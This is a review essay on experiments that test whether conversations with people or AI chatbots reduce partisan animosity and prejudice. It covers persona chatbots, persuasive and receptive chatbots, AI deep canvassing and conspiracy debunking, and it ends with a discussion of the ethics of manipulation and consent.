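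*The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) reports an experiment that paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about twelve minutes and asked each pair to discuss what a perfect day would look like. The researchers told only some of the 478 participants that their partner belonged to the other party. Both groups had the same kind of pleasant chat, but only the informed group had a clear reason to give the other party credit for it. Informed participants rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer than uninformed participants did, but the difference had disappeared three months later.

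A further experiment with 338 people added two political topics. Some pairs explained what they liked about their own party, and others what they disliked about the opposing one. Talking about a perfect day again made people warmer, by 0.41 SD, but neither political conversation had a detectable effect. People who explained their own party's strengths also felt less listened to. Each group was so small that the experiment could have missed a small benefit, especially for the pairs who criticized each other's parties. Those pairs talked longer than the others, and in many of the recordings people agreed with criticisms of their own party.

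Researchers still disagree about whether the topic matters. *When Does Interparty Conversation Harm or Heal Affective Polarization?* reports that political conversation reduces animosity, but less than non-political conversation does. *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations* describes a larger experiment that varied how political the topics were and how much people disagreed about them. Neither predicted which conversations went well, and the assigned topic explained only 2% of the variation in outcomes. Conversations went better when people felt their partner had listened to them. This is only a correlation, and people who end up liking a partner may remember that partner as a better listener.

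Conversations across party lines can reduce hostility even when politics comes up. The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross party conversations* describes meetings in the Philadelphia area in which more than 500 people read a short article about common ground between the parties and then talked in person. Hostility fell by almost 20%. Santoro and Broockman found that the benefit faded completely, but CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* reports an experiment in which a conversation across party lines still reduced affective polarization three months later.

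### Replacing the person with a chatbot

Meetings between members of opposing parties are hard to arrange, and the people who most dislike the other party may refuse to attend. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies, with 3,960 American partisans in total, that tested whether a chatbot could take the other person's place.

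| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | 608, both parties | A human or a chatbot as partner for a talk about immigration | As unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death with a human, 5.06 with a chatbot |
| Before and after | 500, both parties | The same people before and after ten minutes with an outgroup chatbot, on the environment | Outgroup rating up 4.3 degrees |
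| Three groups | 679 Democrats | Ten minutes with an outgroup chatbot, a chatbot about cats and dogs, or a video game | Outgroup rating of 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 degrees |
| Choice | 1,069, both parties | Five minutes with an outgroup chatbot, on immigration, or the cats-and-dogs chatbot | 67% and 61% chose to talk to a real opponent |
| One-week follow-up | 1,104 Democrats | Five minutes with an outgroup chatbot, on the environment, or the cats-and-dogs chatbot | Outgroup rating 9.75 degrees higher at once, 1.03 higher a week later |

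The aversion study measured how much people would put up with to avoid a political opponent. Participants chose repeatedly between three minutes of conversation and a period of reflecting on their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the reflection after each choice until they found the point at which that person had no preference. Participants then had to complete their last choice, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

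On average, participants found a conversation with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a chatbot. But the medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant found a human only slightly worse than a chatbot. Most of the difference in the averages came from a minority with a very strong aversion to human opponents. These people might accept a chatbot when they would accept no other form of contact. People also seem to overestimate how unpleasant these conversations will be, since participants in the experiment that CIVICA describes enjoyed talking to the other side as much as talking to their own.

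In the before-and-after study, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer as an American consumer who identified with the other party. They gave it no positions to defend. Participants had ten minutes with the chatbot to learn how that party thinks about environmental policy, and their average rating of the party rose from 29.3 to 33.7 degrees. The thermometer gap fell by 6.2 degrees among Democrats and 5.2 among Republicans, mostly because participants warmed toward the other party, but also because they cooled slightly toward their own. Nearly half of the participants became warmer toward the other party, and most of the others did not change.

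This study had no control group, so something other than the chatbot's party might have caused the change. The three-group study had two control groups. Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans about 12 degrees warmer than Democrats who had debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot or had played Space Invaders. The last two groups gave almost identical ratings, so chatting with an AI does not by itself make people warmer toward Republicans.

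The outgroup chatbot group ended up with 198 people, while the other two had 244 and 237. The researchers had excluded people for switching browser tabs more than twice, among other reasons. If Democrats who disliked the Republican chatbot were more likely to be excluded, the remaining ratings would overstate the effect. The researchers had no earlier ratings to check this against. But the follow-up study recorded ratings beforehand and found an immediate effect nearly as large, so exclusions probably explain little of the result.

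The choice study offers the best evidence that the chatbots changed behavior as well as survey answers. After five minutes with one of the two chatbots, participants chose whether to spend three minutes talking with a real member of the other party or reflecting on their own death, and then had to do what they chose. An outgroup chatbot raised the share choosing the conversation from 61% to 67%, or about one more person in seventeen. The effect is statistically significant, but its true size could be much smaller. It was clearer among Republicans than among Democrats, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

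### A week later

In the follow-up study, 924 of the 1,104 Democrats returned after a week. The initial gain of 9.75 degrees had shrunk to 1.03 (95% interval −0.41 to 2.47). The remaining effect was not statistically significant in the researchers' preregistered main analysis.

Many of these Democrats rated Republicans at or near 0, which makes comparing average ratings less reliable, so the researchers also compared ranks. They ordered the ratings from coldest to warmest and replaced each one with its position, so a move from 0 to 5 could count as much as a move from 40 to 60 if both passed the same number of people. By this method, the effect was 0.39 SD immediately after the conversation and 0.08 SD a week later, about a fifth as large but still statistically significant.

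Lira Luttges and colleagues also pooled these answers with a one-week follow-up of the three-group study, 1,467 people in total. The pooled effect was also significant, at 0.12 SD, and was larger among the more extreme half of partisans (0.26 SD). However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, and it had to ignore people's starting points in both studies because the three-group study had no earlier ratings. In the follow-up study alone, the effect is 0.11 SD if we ignore starting points and 0.05 SD if we account for them. Some of the apparent lasting effect is therefore due to the people who talked to the outgroup chatbot having started out slightly warmer.

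The lasting gain could plausibly be about one degree or zero. Even a one-degree gain would barely change a national average unless people had such conversations repeatedly, and the researchers did not test whether gains from repeated conversations accumulate.

### Do the chatbots work by correcting misperceptions?

Lira Luttges and colleagues think that the chatbots reduce animosity mainly by correcting misperceptions. In the before-and-after study, participants answered six questions about how much they consider the environment when they buy and use things. They also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers then put the same questions to the chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more concern for the environment, the averages were:

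| | Members of the party | What the other party guessed | The chatbot representing the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Democrats thought that the average Republican cared little about the environment (2.16), when in fact he or she cared a fair amount (3.73). The Republican chatbot expressed less concern about the environment (3.08) than real Republicans did, and the Democratic chatbot expressed more than real Democrats did. A Democrat who learned from the Republican chatbot could still end up closer to the truth, because the chatbot's position was nearer to the real Republican average than Democrats' guess was. After the conversation, the typical error in Democrats' guesses fell from 1.68 points to 1.05.

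The chatbot was a worse guide for Republicans. Their average guess about Democrats was only 0.19 points too low, while the Democratic chatbot was 0.43 points too high. Their guesses still became slightly more accurate, and the typical error fell from 0.70 to 0.54. This was possible because individual Republicans often guessed far too high or too low, but their errors mostly cancelled out in the average. Still, a chatbot that exaggerates a party's views could mislead people who understand that party well. The researchers suggest that developers could reduce this risk by checking a chatbot's answers against surveys of real voters.

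To support their explanation, Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that Democrats whose guesses improved more also warmed more. Republicans showed no such relationship but still warmed by about 3.5 degrees, so something other than better knowledge must have warmed them, perhaps just a courteous conversation or a wish to please the researchers.

The researchers also had a language model score the transcripts for how strongly each chatbot contradicted stereotypes of the group it represented. The outgroup chatbots averaged 2.83 out of 5, and the cats-and-dogs chatbot averaged 1.33. This difference is weak evidence about what caused the warming, because the model was instructed to give the lowest score to any chatbot that represented no group. In a more informative comparison, among Democrats who had all talked to the Republican chatbot, those whose chatbot contradicted stereotypes more learned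 slightly more. However, the estimated effect of this content on warmth through increased knowledge was not statistically significant.

Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that a political disagreement is easier to bear with a chatbot because nobody is there to judge you. That might explain why the political conversations in their study warmed people toward the other party when those in Santoro and Broockman's did not. If this explanation is right, chatbots work differently from human contact, which Pettigrew and Tropp found to work mainly through emotion.

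But the two experiments also gave people different tasks. Santoro and Broockman asked people to explain why they preferred their own party, or what they disliked about the other one, which invites them to defend a side. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked people to find out what the other party thinks. In one of their conversations, the Republican chatbot called for protecting the environment along with jobs and growth, a position many Democrats would find fairly agreeable. Perhaps these participants warmed because they discovered unexpected agreement, and would have warmed with a human partner too. Neither experiment compared a human and a chatbot in the same kind of conversation.

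### Varying party and agreement separately

In ordinary life, people from the other party usually also disagree with you, so it is hard to know whether their party or their opinions affect your feelings. Researchers can separate the two by giving a chatbot any combination of party and opinion. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test a theory called expectation violation. According to the theory, people treat someone as a typical member of a group until that person does something unexpected. They then pay more attention to the individual and may revise their view of the group. For example, a Democrat who already expects Republicans to argue for tax cuts learns nothing new about them from one who does, but she might if a Republican shares her objection to tariffs.

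In September 2025, 1,983 American adults chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote a few sentences about their position. They then talked with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was randomly assigned to speak as a member of their own party or the other party and to agree or disagree with them. Each conversation lasted up to four exchanges, and the chatbot stayed polite throughout.

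Kim and colleagues used as their baseline the group whose chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party and agreed with the participant, because most political talk is among like-minded people. The table shows how the other three groups differed from this baseline. Ratings are in degrees, satisfaction is on a five-point scale, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Chatbot | Thermometer gap | Ingroup rating | Outgroup rating | Satisfaction | Gap after at least a month |
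|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | −2.28 | +0.86 (n.s.) | −0.80 | −0.63 (n.s.) |
| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | −1.03 | +4.27 | −0.28 | −1.23 (n.s.) |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | −0.74 (n.s.) | +2.28 | −0.71 | −1.75 (n.s.) |

All three narrowed the gap, but in different ways. Talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them mostly made people warmer toward that party. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed with them made people colder toward their own side and left their animosity toward the other side roughly unchanged.

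Participants changed their beliefs about other people's positions on the issue, but not their own positions. After talking to a chatbot that spoke as a member of the other party and agreed with them, they thought the two parties were almost 10 points closer together on the issue, on a 100-point scale. None of the conversations reduced support for political violence or undemocratic practices, but support was already so low that it had little room to fall.

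The comparison between the two agreeing chatbots is the most informative because their instructions differed only in the party they claimed to represent. The outgroup rating was 4.27 degrees higher when the chatbot claimed to belong to the other party than when it claimed to belong to the user's own. Neither agreement nor politeness alone can therefore explain the warming.

The evidence about disagreement is weaker. Kim and colleagues found it hard to make the chatbot disagree firmly, so they gave the two disagreeing versions a longer instruction, which explained that people overestimate how extreme the other party is and told the chatbot to correct that misperception. The agreeing versions had no such instruction, so the two kinds of chatbot differed in more than whether they disagreed. The disagreeing chatbots were also so polite that many participants missed the disagreement. Only 54%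 of participants assigned a disagreeing chatbot from their own party said it mostly disagreed, compared with 63% of those assigned one from the other party.

When Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had recognized their chatbot's position, the opponent that agreed with them narrowed the gap by 6.15 degrees, while the one that disagreed narrowed it by 1.81 degrees, a change that was not statistically significant. They think this suggests that the full results understate the effect of unexpected conversations. But recognition was not random, so the remaining groups may differ in other ways, such as how carefully people read.

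Expectation violation predicts that the two unexpected conversations, with an agreeing opponent or a disagreeing ally, will narrow the gap more than an ordinary argument with an opponent. But among all participants, the disagreeing ally narrowed it by about as much (3.12 degrees) as the disagreeing opponent (3.02). Kim and colleagues found a significant difference of 2.69 degrees between the two unexpected conversations and the two expected ones. However, they had not preregistered that comparison, and much of the difference comes from the agreeing opponent's strong result and the baseline's poor one.

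People also rated the unexpected chatbots, the agreeing opponent and the disagreeing ally, as less accurate representatives of their parties than the two predictable ones. This skepticism is reasonable, since a chatbot can invent a Republican with any opinion. The approach is also limited because a chatbot that always agreed with the user would give a false picture of the other party. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by using a chatbot that argued without claiming to belong to a party.

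At least a month later, 1,627 participants completed another survey that the researchers presented as unrelated. No group differed significantly from the baseline in its feelings toward either party. The clearest lasting effect was among people who had talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them. They still thought their party was further from their own position than people in the baseline group did.

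### Could participants have been trying to please the researchers?

Both projects are vulnerable to demand effects. The risk is greater in the work by Lira Luttges and colleagues, because participants who had questioned an outgroup chatbot could guess the purpose far more easily than those who had argued about cats and dogs.

Kim and colleagues cannot rule out demand effects, in which participants try to give researchers the results they want. But every participant had a political conversation with one of four partisan chatbots. To produce the results by trying to please, they would have had to guess which chatbot the researchers expected to reduce polarization most, without having seen the other three. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which people behaved much the same even after learning an experiment's purpose. They treat their immediate results as an upper limit on any lasting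 change.

In Santoro and Broockman's experiment on conversations between people, most participants who discussed their political differences knew that their partner came from the other party. They could have guessed the study's purpose at least as easily as those who discussed a perfect day, yet they did not become significantly warmer. Either they felt no pressure to please, or the unpleasantness of disagreeing cancelled its effect.

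A brief but real change of heart and a polite answer would both disappear within weeks, so the fading of the effects does not show which one occurred. The choice study is harder to explain as politeness, because participants who chose the real conversation had to go through with it, and some evidently wanted to avoid it. However, it is one result with a modest effect, and the researchers did not report whether the participants also felt warmer toward the other party.

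### The effect depends on the comparison

The size of the effect depends on what the outgroup chatbot is compared with. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the gap in the baseline group widened by about 1.8 degrees during the conversation, so part of the other chatbots' advantage was avoiding this increase. Compared with people's own feelings beforehand, the opposing-party chatbot that agreed with them narrowed the gap by about 3 degrees, rather than the more than 5 degrees measured against the baseline group. The two disagreeing chatbots narrowed it by about 1 degree each. The larger figures are appropriate if people would otherwise talk to a chatbot that shares their party and opinions, but the smaller ones are more accurate if they would otherwise not discuss politics.

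The comparisons in Lira Luttges and colleagues' choice and follow-up studies have a different weakness, because the chatbots differed in manner as well as party. The researchers told the outgroup chatbot to be warm and funny, acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's views, and admit its own party's mistakes. They told the cats-and-dogs chatbot to argue and look for points of disagreement. In the follow-up study, Democrats therefore talked to either an unusually charming Republican chatbot or a mildly quarrelsome one with no party.

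Charm probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the three-group study used simpler instructions. A language model rated the outgroup chatbot in those transcripts about as friendly as the cats-and-dogs chatbot and slightly less empathetic, yet the outgroup chatbot had the largest effect. But the cats-and-dogs conversations contained no politics, so none of the studies shows whether people would have warmed as much after thinking calmly about a political issue on their own. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) suggests this could matter. Its participants argued for or against their own position on a political issue, and an AI dialogue partner did not reduce affective polarization significantly more than a task without AI.

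Both projects also covered a limited range of participants and topics. Lira Luttges and colleagues included only Democrats in the two studies that compared ratings with a control group. Democrats start out colder toward the other party than Republicans do, and they had much larger misperceptions to correct. All of the team's evidence about warmth comes from conversations about the environment, an issue on which Republicans were less extreme than Democrats supposed. An accurate chatbot could offer less reassurance on an issue where the parties really are far apart.

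Kim and colleagues studied both Democrats and Republicans and let people choose their own issue, including abortion and guns. A chatbot that spoke as a member of the other party but agreed with the participant reduced the gap on both economic and other issues. Compared with the baseline, the gap fell by 6.7 degrees among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans, so results from Democrats alone may overstate how much such chatbots would reduce it across the whole country.

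### Would people choose to use them?

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who talked to whichever chatbot the researchers gave them. People using an assistant at home can choose, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that few would choose a chatbot from the other party. Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion. After talking to either chatbot from the other party, they were less willing to have similar political discussions again. Talking to the one that shared their opinion reduced polarization the most, but those participants also trusted AI less afterwards than people in the baseline group.

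Lira Luttges and colleagues are more hopeful and propose placing short conversations in news apps and on social media, where millions of people would come across them without looking for them. But on average, their participants found three minutes with an outgroup chatbot about as unpleasant as five minutes thinking about death.

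## Chatbots that argue against the user's position

A chatbot can disagree with someone without claiming to belong to a party, as ordinary assistants do when they point out a weakness in an argument. It can also respond to that person's own reasons, which the fixed texts and videos in the megastudy of 25 treatments could not. In several experiments, such chatbots moved people's opinions toward the middle but often left their feelings about opponents unchanged. Those feelings depended more on the chatbot's manner and on whether it discussed a policy or the people on the other side.

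### Moving people toward the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could moderate opinions on two disputed policies. In the first trial, in December 2024, 811 Americans said what the next administration should do about Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level. Walter excluded people who had already chosen 4, so everyone in the trial could move toward the midpoint.

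Participants then had up to six minutes to chat with a bot built on GPT-4o. In the treatment group, the bot was instructed to bring participants to the midpoint, using fact-checked arguments for each direction. People who wanted to cut support could hear that American aid had cost only about 0.35% of a year's GDP, and people who wanted to increase it could hear that escalation might draw NATO into a wider war.

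Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to validate participants' opinions, supply supporting facts and leave them more confident. The trial therefore compared a chatbot that argued against participants with one that agreed with them, which would exaggerate the effect of arguing if validation made people more extreme. But validation barely made people more extreme. In the control group, 84% kept the same opinion, 9% moved toward the middle and 7% moved away from it. In the treatment group, 33% moved toward the middle and 5% moved away.

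On average, the persuasive chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control did, an effect of about 0.42 SD. Walter describes this as a fall in polarization of about 20 percentage points. Percentage points don't fit a seven-point scale, so this probably means that people's average distance from the middle, perhaps two points at the start, shrank by about 20%. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative in the treatment group fell by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points.

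About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the same question in a survey that Walter had disguised as an unrelated study, with a different researcher's name and a new page design. The effect was still statistically significant. These people had little reason to connect the two surveys, so politeness toward the researcher is unlikely to explain the effect.

Participants' feelings toward their opponents hardly changed. After the chat, the two groups gave similar ratings to people with a very different opinion on Ukraine, and were about equally likely to think such people shared their moral values. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot did report understanding their opponents better. However, these questions concerned people who disagreed about one issue, and participants had rated them at a little over 50 degrees before the chat, so there was less hostility to reduce than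 there is between Democrats and Republicans.

### A chatbot, a paid human and a page of text

In a second trial, in August 2025, Walter asked 838 participants whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some talked to a persuasive chatbot, some talked to a person from the opposite side of the issue who would earn a dollar for moving them toward the middle, and the rest read a page of arguments. All three conditions drew on the same ten arguments.

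People moved 0.24 points toward the middle after reading the page, 0.14 after talking to the chatbot and 0.10 after talking to a person. The 0.10 change was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the three formats. Every group received arguments and nobody had chosen the midpoint at the start, so some of the movement could be random drift toward it.

Surprisingly, a page of text did at least as well as a conversation in Walter's study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. The amount of information may explain the difference. Walter's page contained all ten arguments, while the chatbot typically used four, and Hackenburg and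 colleagues found that chatbots persuaded best when they packed their answers with facts and evidence.

Participants in Walter's trial who said they had learned something new moved further, but those who enjoyed the conversation more did not. Participants who heard more arguments from the chatbot moved less. Walter suspects that the extra arguments added little and put people off. The chatbot may also have given stubborn participants more arguments because it was still trying to convince them.

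The chatbot had slightly better effects on feelings than the human persuaders. Participants' ratings of people with opposing views on immigration rose by 2.5 degrees after a chatbot conversation and fell by 2.7 after a human one. Neither change was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Part of that difference may be an artifact, because participants expecting to meet a human opponent had given unusually warm ratings beforehand. Belief in shared moral values rose significantly in the chatbot group, by 2.9 points. In a dictator game, however, all three groups gave an opponent between 20 and 25 cents out of a dollar, and the trial was too small to detect differences of less than about 7 cents.

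Trying to persuade someone also affected the 275 people whom Walter paid to do it. They became slightly more moderate but came to understand their opponents less and feel a little colder toward them.

### Blunt, receptive and listening chatbots

Hruschka and Appel tested whether the tone of an argument matters. They drew on research into conversational receptiveness, the use of language that shows thoughtful engagement with an opposing view. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues developed a way to score text for this quality and a recipe for writing more receptively. They found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

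*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes an updated version of the score. Phrases such as "I understand" and "you are right" raise it most, and words such as "maybe" and "sometimes" raise it slightly. Negations such as "would not" and limiting words such as "just" and "only" lower it. In the paper's experiments, training one person to write receptively led a political opponent to write more receptively too, and a single receptive message improved the opponent's view of both the writer and the writer's group.

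Hruschka and Appel applied the recipe to chatbots in two experiments in early 2025, with 1,035 Americans in total. Participants gave their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy, then wrote a few sentences about the issue on which they were most extreme. They sent at least six messages to a chatbot, built on GPT-4o-mini and clearly labelled as AI, which argued against them in one of three ways:

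- The blunt version argued firmly and avoided receptive phrases.
- The receptive version acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its claims and avoided flat contradiction.
- The listening version did the same and also ended each message with active listening, mainly by asking questions.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a participant opposes all new gun laws. The blunt version might tell him he is wrong, because background checks do not stop lawful owners from buying guns. The receptive version might say it understands his concern for lawful owners, but that checks may sometimes stop a dangerous buyer. The listening version might then ask what checks, if any, he would consider fair. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

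The table shows the differences between versions, in standard deviations (SD). Positive numbers mean that the first version reduced polarization more. For the thermometer and trait ratings, participants rated people who disagreed with them on the chosen issue.

| Comparison | Opinion on the issue | Thermometer | Trait ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening and firefighters | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
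| Listening and blunt | n.s. | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Receptive and firefighters (first experiment only) | n.s. | −0.01 (n.s.) | 0.21 (n.s.) |
| Receptive and blunt (first experiment only) | n.s. | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The blunt version moderated opinions by 0.28 SD compared with the firefighters chat, almost exactly as much as the listening version did. Tone therefore had no detectable effect on opinions, but it clearly affected feelings. On the thermometer, the listening version's advantage over the blunt one was more than twice its advantage over the firefighters chat, which implies that the blunt version made people colder toward their opponents. The trait ratings show no such harm. Still, a rude but well-informed assistant could plausibly moderate someone's opinion while increasing their dislike of people who disagree.

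Without the questions, the receptive version did much better than the blunt one but no better than a chat about firefighters. Courtesy may mainly prevent damage, while the questions add warmth, but one experiment with this version is not enough to be sure. Each chatbot also chose its own arguments, so the versions could have differed in content as well as tone. But they changed opinions equally, so their arguments were probably about equally strong.

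Participants who talked to the listening version were more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them than those who talked to the blunt version (0.29 SD). They also wrote more receptively during the chat, but not when they later replied to another participant on a different topic. Feeling thermometer ratings rose by only about 2 degrees on average across all versions, and Hruschka and Appel measured this change only immediately after the conversation.

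### Why defending your own view can reduce polarization

Teachers sometimes make students argue for a position they reject, and classroom studies have found that this reduces polarization. In theory, people are best at persuading themselves, because they think harder about arguments they have to produce. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) expected the same effect with a chatbot but found the opposite in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*.

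The researchers recruited 527 American partisans, of whom 469 argued with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. To hide the study's purpose, they said they were collecting opinions to train AI. They introduced the chat as a role-playing game in which the participant meets an outspoken acquaintance at a party and must take the opposite side. They randomly assigned participants to argue for or against their own view.

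The chatbot took the opposite side from the one each participant had to argue. If a woman who supports voting by mail had to defend it, she would have to deal with the best objections to her view. She would instead spend about 15 minutes hearing a fluent case for what she already believes if her task were to attack it.

Zhu and colleagues measured affective polarization as the difference between how participants rated people who shared their view on the issue and people who opposed it. This difference fell 0.21 SD more among participants who argued for their own view than among those who argued against it, and their opinions moved 0.20 SD further toward the other side. The researchers conclude that the benefit came partly from hearing the chatbot's opposing arguments. Participants who argued against their own view did not hear those arguments, and the chatbot's eloquent support for their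 real opinion may have discouraged them from reconsidering it.

The comparisons with the essay writers support this explanation. Among people defending their own view, answering a chatbot moved opinions 0.43 SD further than writing an essay did, and made people better at seeing the other side's perspective in the moment. Among people arguing against their own view, the chatbot moved opinions no further than an essay did and made people worse at seeing the other side's perspective. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few essay writers. For people defending their own view, the chatbot also reduced affective polarization by 0.33 SD more than the essay did, a difference just short of statistical significance.

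About 17% of the participants asked to argue against their own view did not, which may have weakened that task's effect. The pattern was similar when the researchers included only people who had followed the instructions.

The chatbot also varied in tone, either debating to win or looking for common ground. Tone made no significant difference to people who defended their own view, which seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's results. But the debating chatbot may have been less harsh than their blunt chatbot, because it was part of a game and ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. Among people who argued against their own view, the cooperative chatbot reduced affective polarization by 0.26 SD more than the debating one.

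Two weeks later, 350 participants returned for a second session on a new issue. Those who had defended their own view no longer showed their earlier drop in affective polarization. However, they were now rating their opponents on the new issue, so the experiment cannot show whether they still felt warmer toward their original opponents. People who had argued against their own view had become slightly more inclined to consider other perspectives in general, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and one positive result among many could easily be chance.

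Defending one's own view to a chatbot also appeared to reduce support for democratic norms, by 0.35 SD relative to the essay group. Many participants started with the highest possible score, so the measure could detect declines more easily than improvements.

### Hostility toward immigrants and Jews

Two other experiments targeted hostility toward groups other than political parties. The first adapted deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long conversation with a voter, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories about the group. In field experiments with human canvassers, deep canvassing reduced hostility toward unauthorized immigrants for at least four months, while otherwise identical conversations without the stories had no detectable effect.

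In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a language model as the canvasser. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with it about immigration or about smartphones. Those who talked about immigration became less prejudiced (d = −0.12) and more supportive of policies that favour immigrants (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but it lasted longer than the warmth produced by outgroup chatbots.

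The transcripts suggest that stories changed attitudes more than facts did. Attitudes changed most when the AI asked about a participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. This evidence is correlational, and people who readily admit their lack of experience may also be easier to influence.

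In the second experiment, reported in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group described their belief and their evidence for it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to refute both with facts. A control group discussed working from home with the same model, and a third group read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

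The debate lowered confidence in the theory by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with the control conversation, and by 9.3 points compared with the warning. People who read the warning had as much reason to give a socially acceptable answer as people who debated, so the arguments themselves probably caused the debate's larger effect.

Average favorability toward Jews did not change significantly, but most participants had not been hostile to begin with. Among the 266 who had rated Jews below 50, favorability rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the changes in belief and favorability remained a month later. The evidence that the change in favorability lasted is weaker, because a direct comparison of the groups after a month found a significant effect only on belief.

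### Changing an opinion and changing a feeling

Across these experiments, opinions and feelings often changed separately. Walter's first chatbot changed opinions about Ukraine without making people feel warmer toward their opponents, while the outgroup chatbots of Kim and colleagues changed feelings but not participants' own positions. Both changed in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but they estimate that changes of opinion accounted for only 15% of the extra fall in affective polarization from defending one's own view.

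The most effective methods for changing opinions and feelings also differ. Hackenburg and colleagues told chatbots to use various strategies to change opinions on 707 British political issues. Giving facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots told to use deep canvassing shifted opinions less than either group. But deep canvassing reduced prejudice toward immigrants, and in Hruschka and Appel's experiments, a change of tone had a considerable effect on feelings and none on opinions.

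Facts, and not only tone, can change feelings, since they made hostile participants warmer toward Jews. The subject of the facts may matter more than the tone. A conspiracy theory is a false belief about a group of people, so refuting it removes a reason to dislike them. Learning what aid to Ukraine costs tells people nothing about the character of those who want more or less of it. This would also explain why outgroup chatbots, which give people information about the other party's members, affected feelings more than Walter's did. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied both the tone and the subject of the facts.

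If this is right, an assistant will do little to reduce partisan animosity by explaining policy accurately. It would do more by correcting false beliefs about the other party's supporters and by disagreeing with users without contempt.

### Should anyone design an assistant to change political feelings?

Many people would object to a company adjusting how its users feel about their political opponents, even if the aim were to make them kinder. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper on persuasion and deception by language models, discusses a common distinction between rational persuasion, which respects a person's autonomy, and manipulation, which undermines it. The findings about tone strengthen the worry about manipulation, since someone who warms to her opponents after a chatbot asks her considerate questions may have learned nothing new about them.

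Depolarization is also a less neutral goal than it appears. Walter chose the midpoint of the scale because people agree that depolarization is worthwhile but disagree about which position is right. But the midpoint on Ukraine was the existing policy, so the chatbot was in effect defending the status quo. Hruschka and Appel do not consider depolarization a reasonable goal when one side holds racist, sexist or homophobic views, and warn that a chatbot could persuade people to see value in the views of people who oppress a minority.

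A developer might answer that users would welcome less hostility if they thought about it carefully. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* warns that this kind of argument could license a more insidious manipulation, in which a model pushes people toward whatever it predicts will be good for them in the long run.

Disclosure would address part of the objection. Rabb and colleagues suggest disclosing a chatbot's goals and instructions, and they run a public website, DebunkBot, where people can choose to argue with one. But these experiments provide little evidence of how well a chatbot works once users know its aim. Zhu and colleagues concealed the purpose until the end, and Walter told the human persuaders not to reveal their own purpose.

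Consent is harder to obtain outside an experiment. Walter's participants knew that they would have a political conversation with an AI, and Walter argues that the conversation exposed them to no more risk than any other political conversation. Someone who opens an assistant for help with a tax form has not agreed to a political conversation, and even a user who asks about politics has not agreed to let the assistant try to change her feelings.

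Letting users choose is a better answer. Braver Angels, an American citizens' movement, offers its members an AI tool that coaches them as they rehearse difficult political conversations. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype for people who want to work through a moral disagreement. In an experiment described in *Beyond argumentation*, an AI that used Socratic dialogue moderated people's views by leading them to consider other perspectives, and they felt as much in control as participants in the other conditions. This is only modestly reassuring, because successful manipulation would also leave people feeling in control. Tools that people must choose to use also reach fewer people, as with outgroup chatbots.

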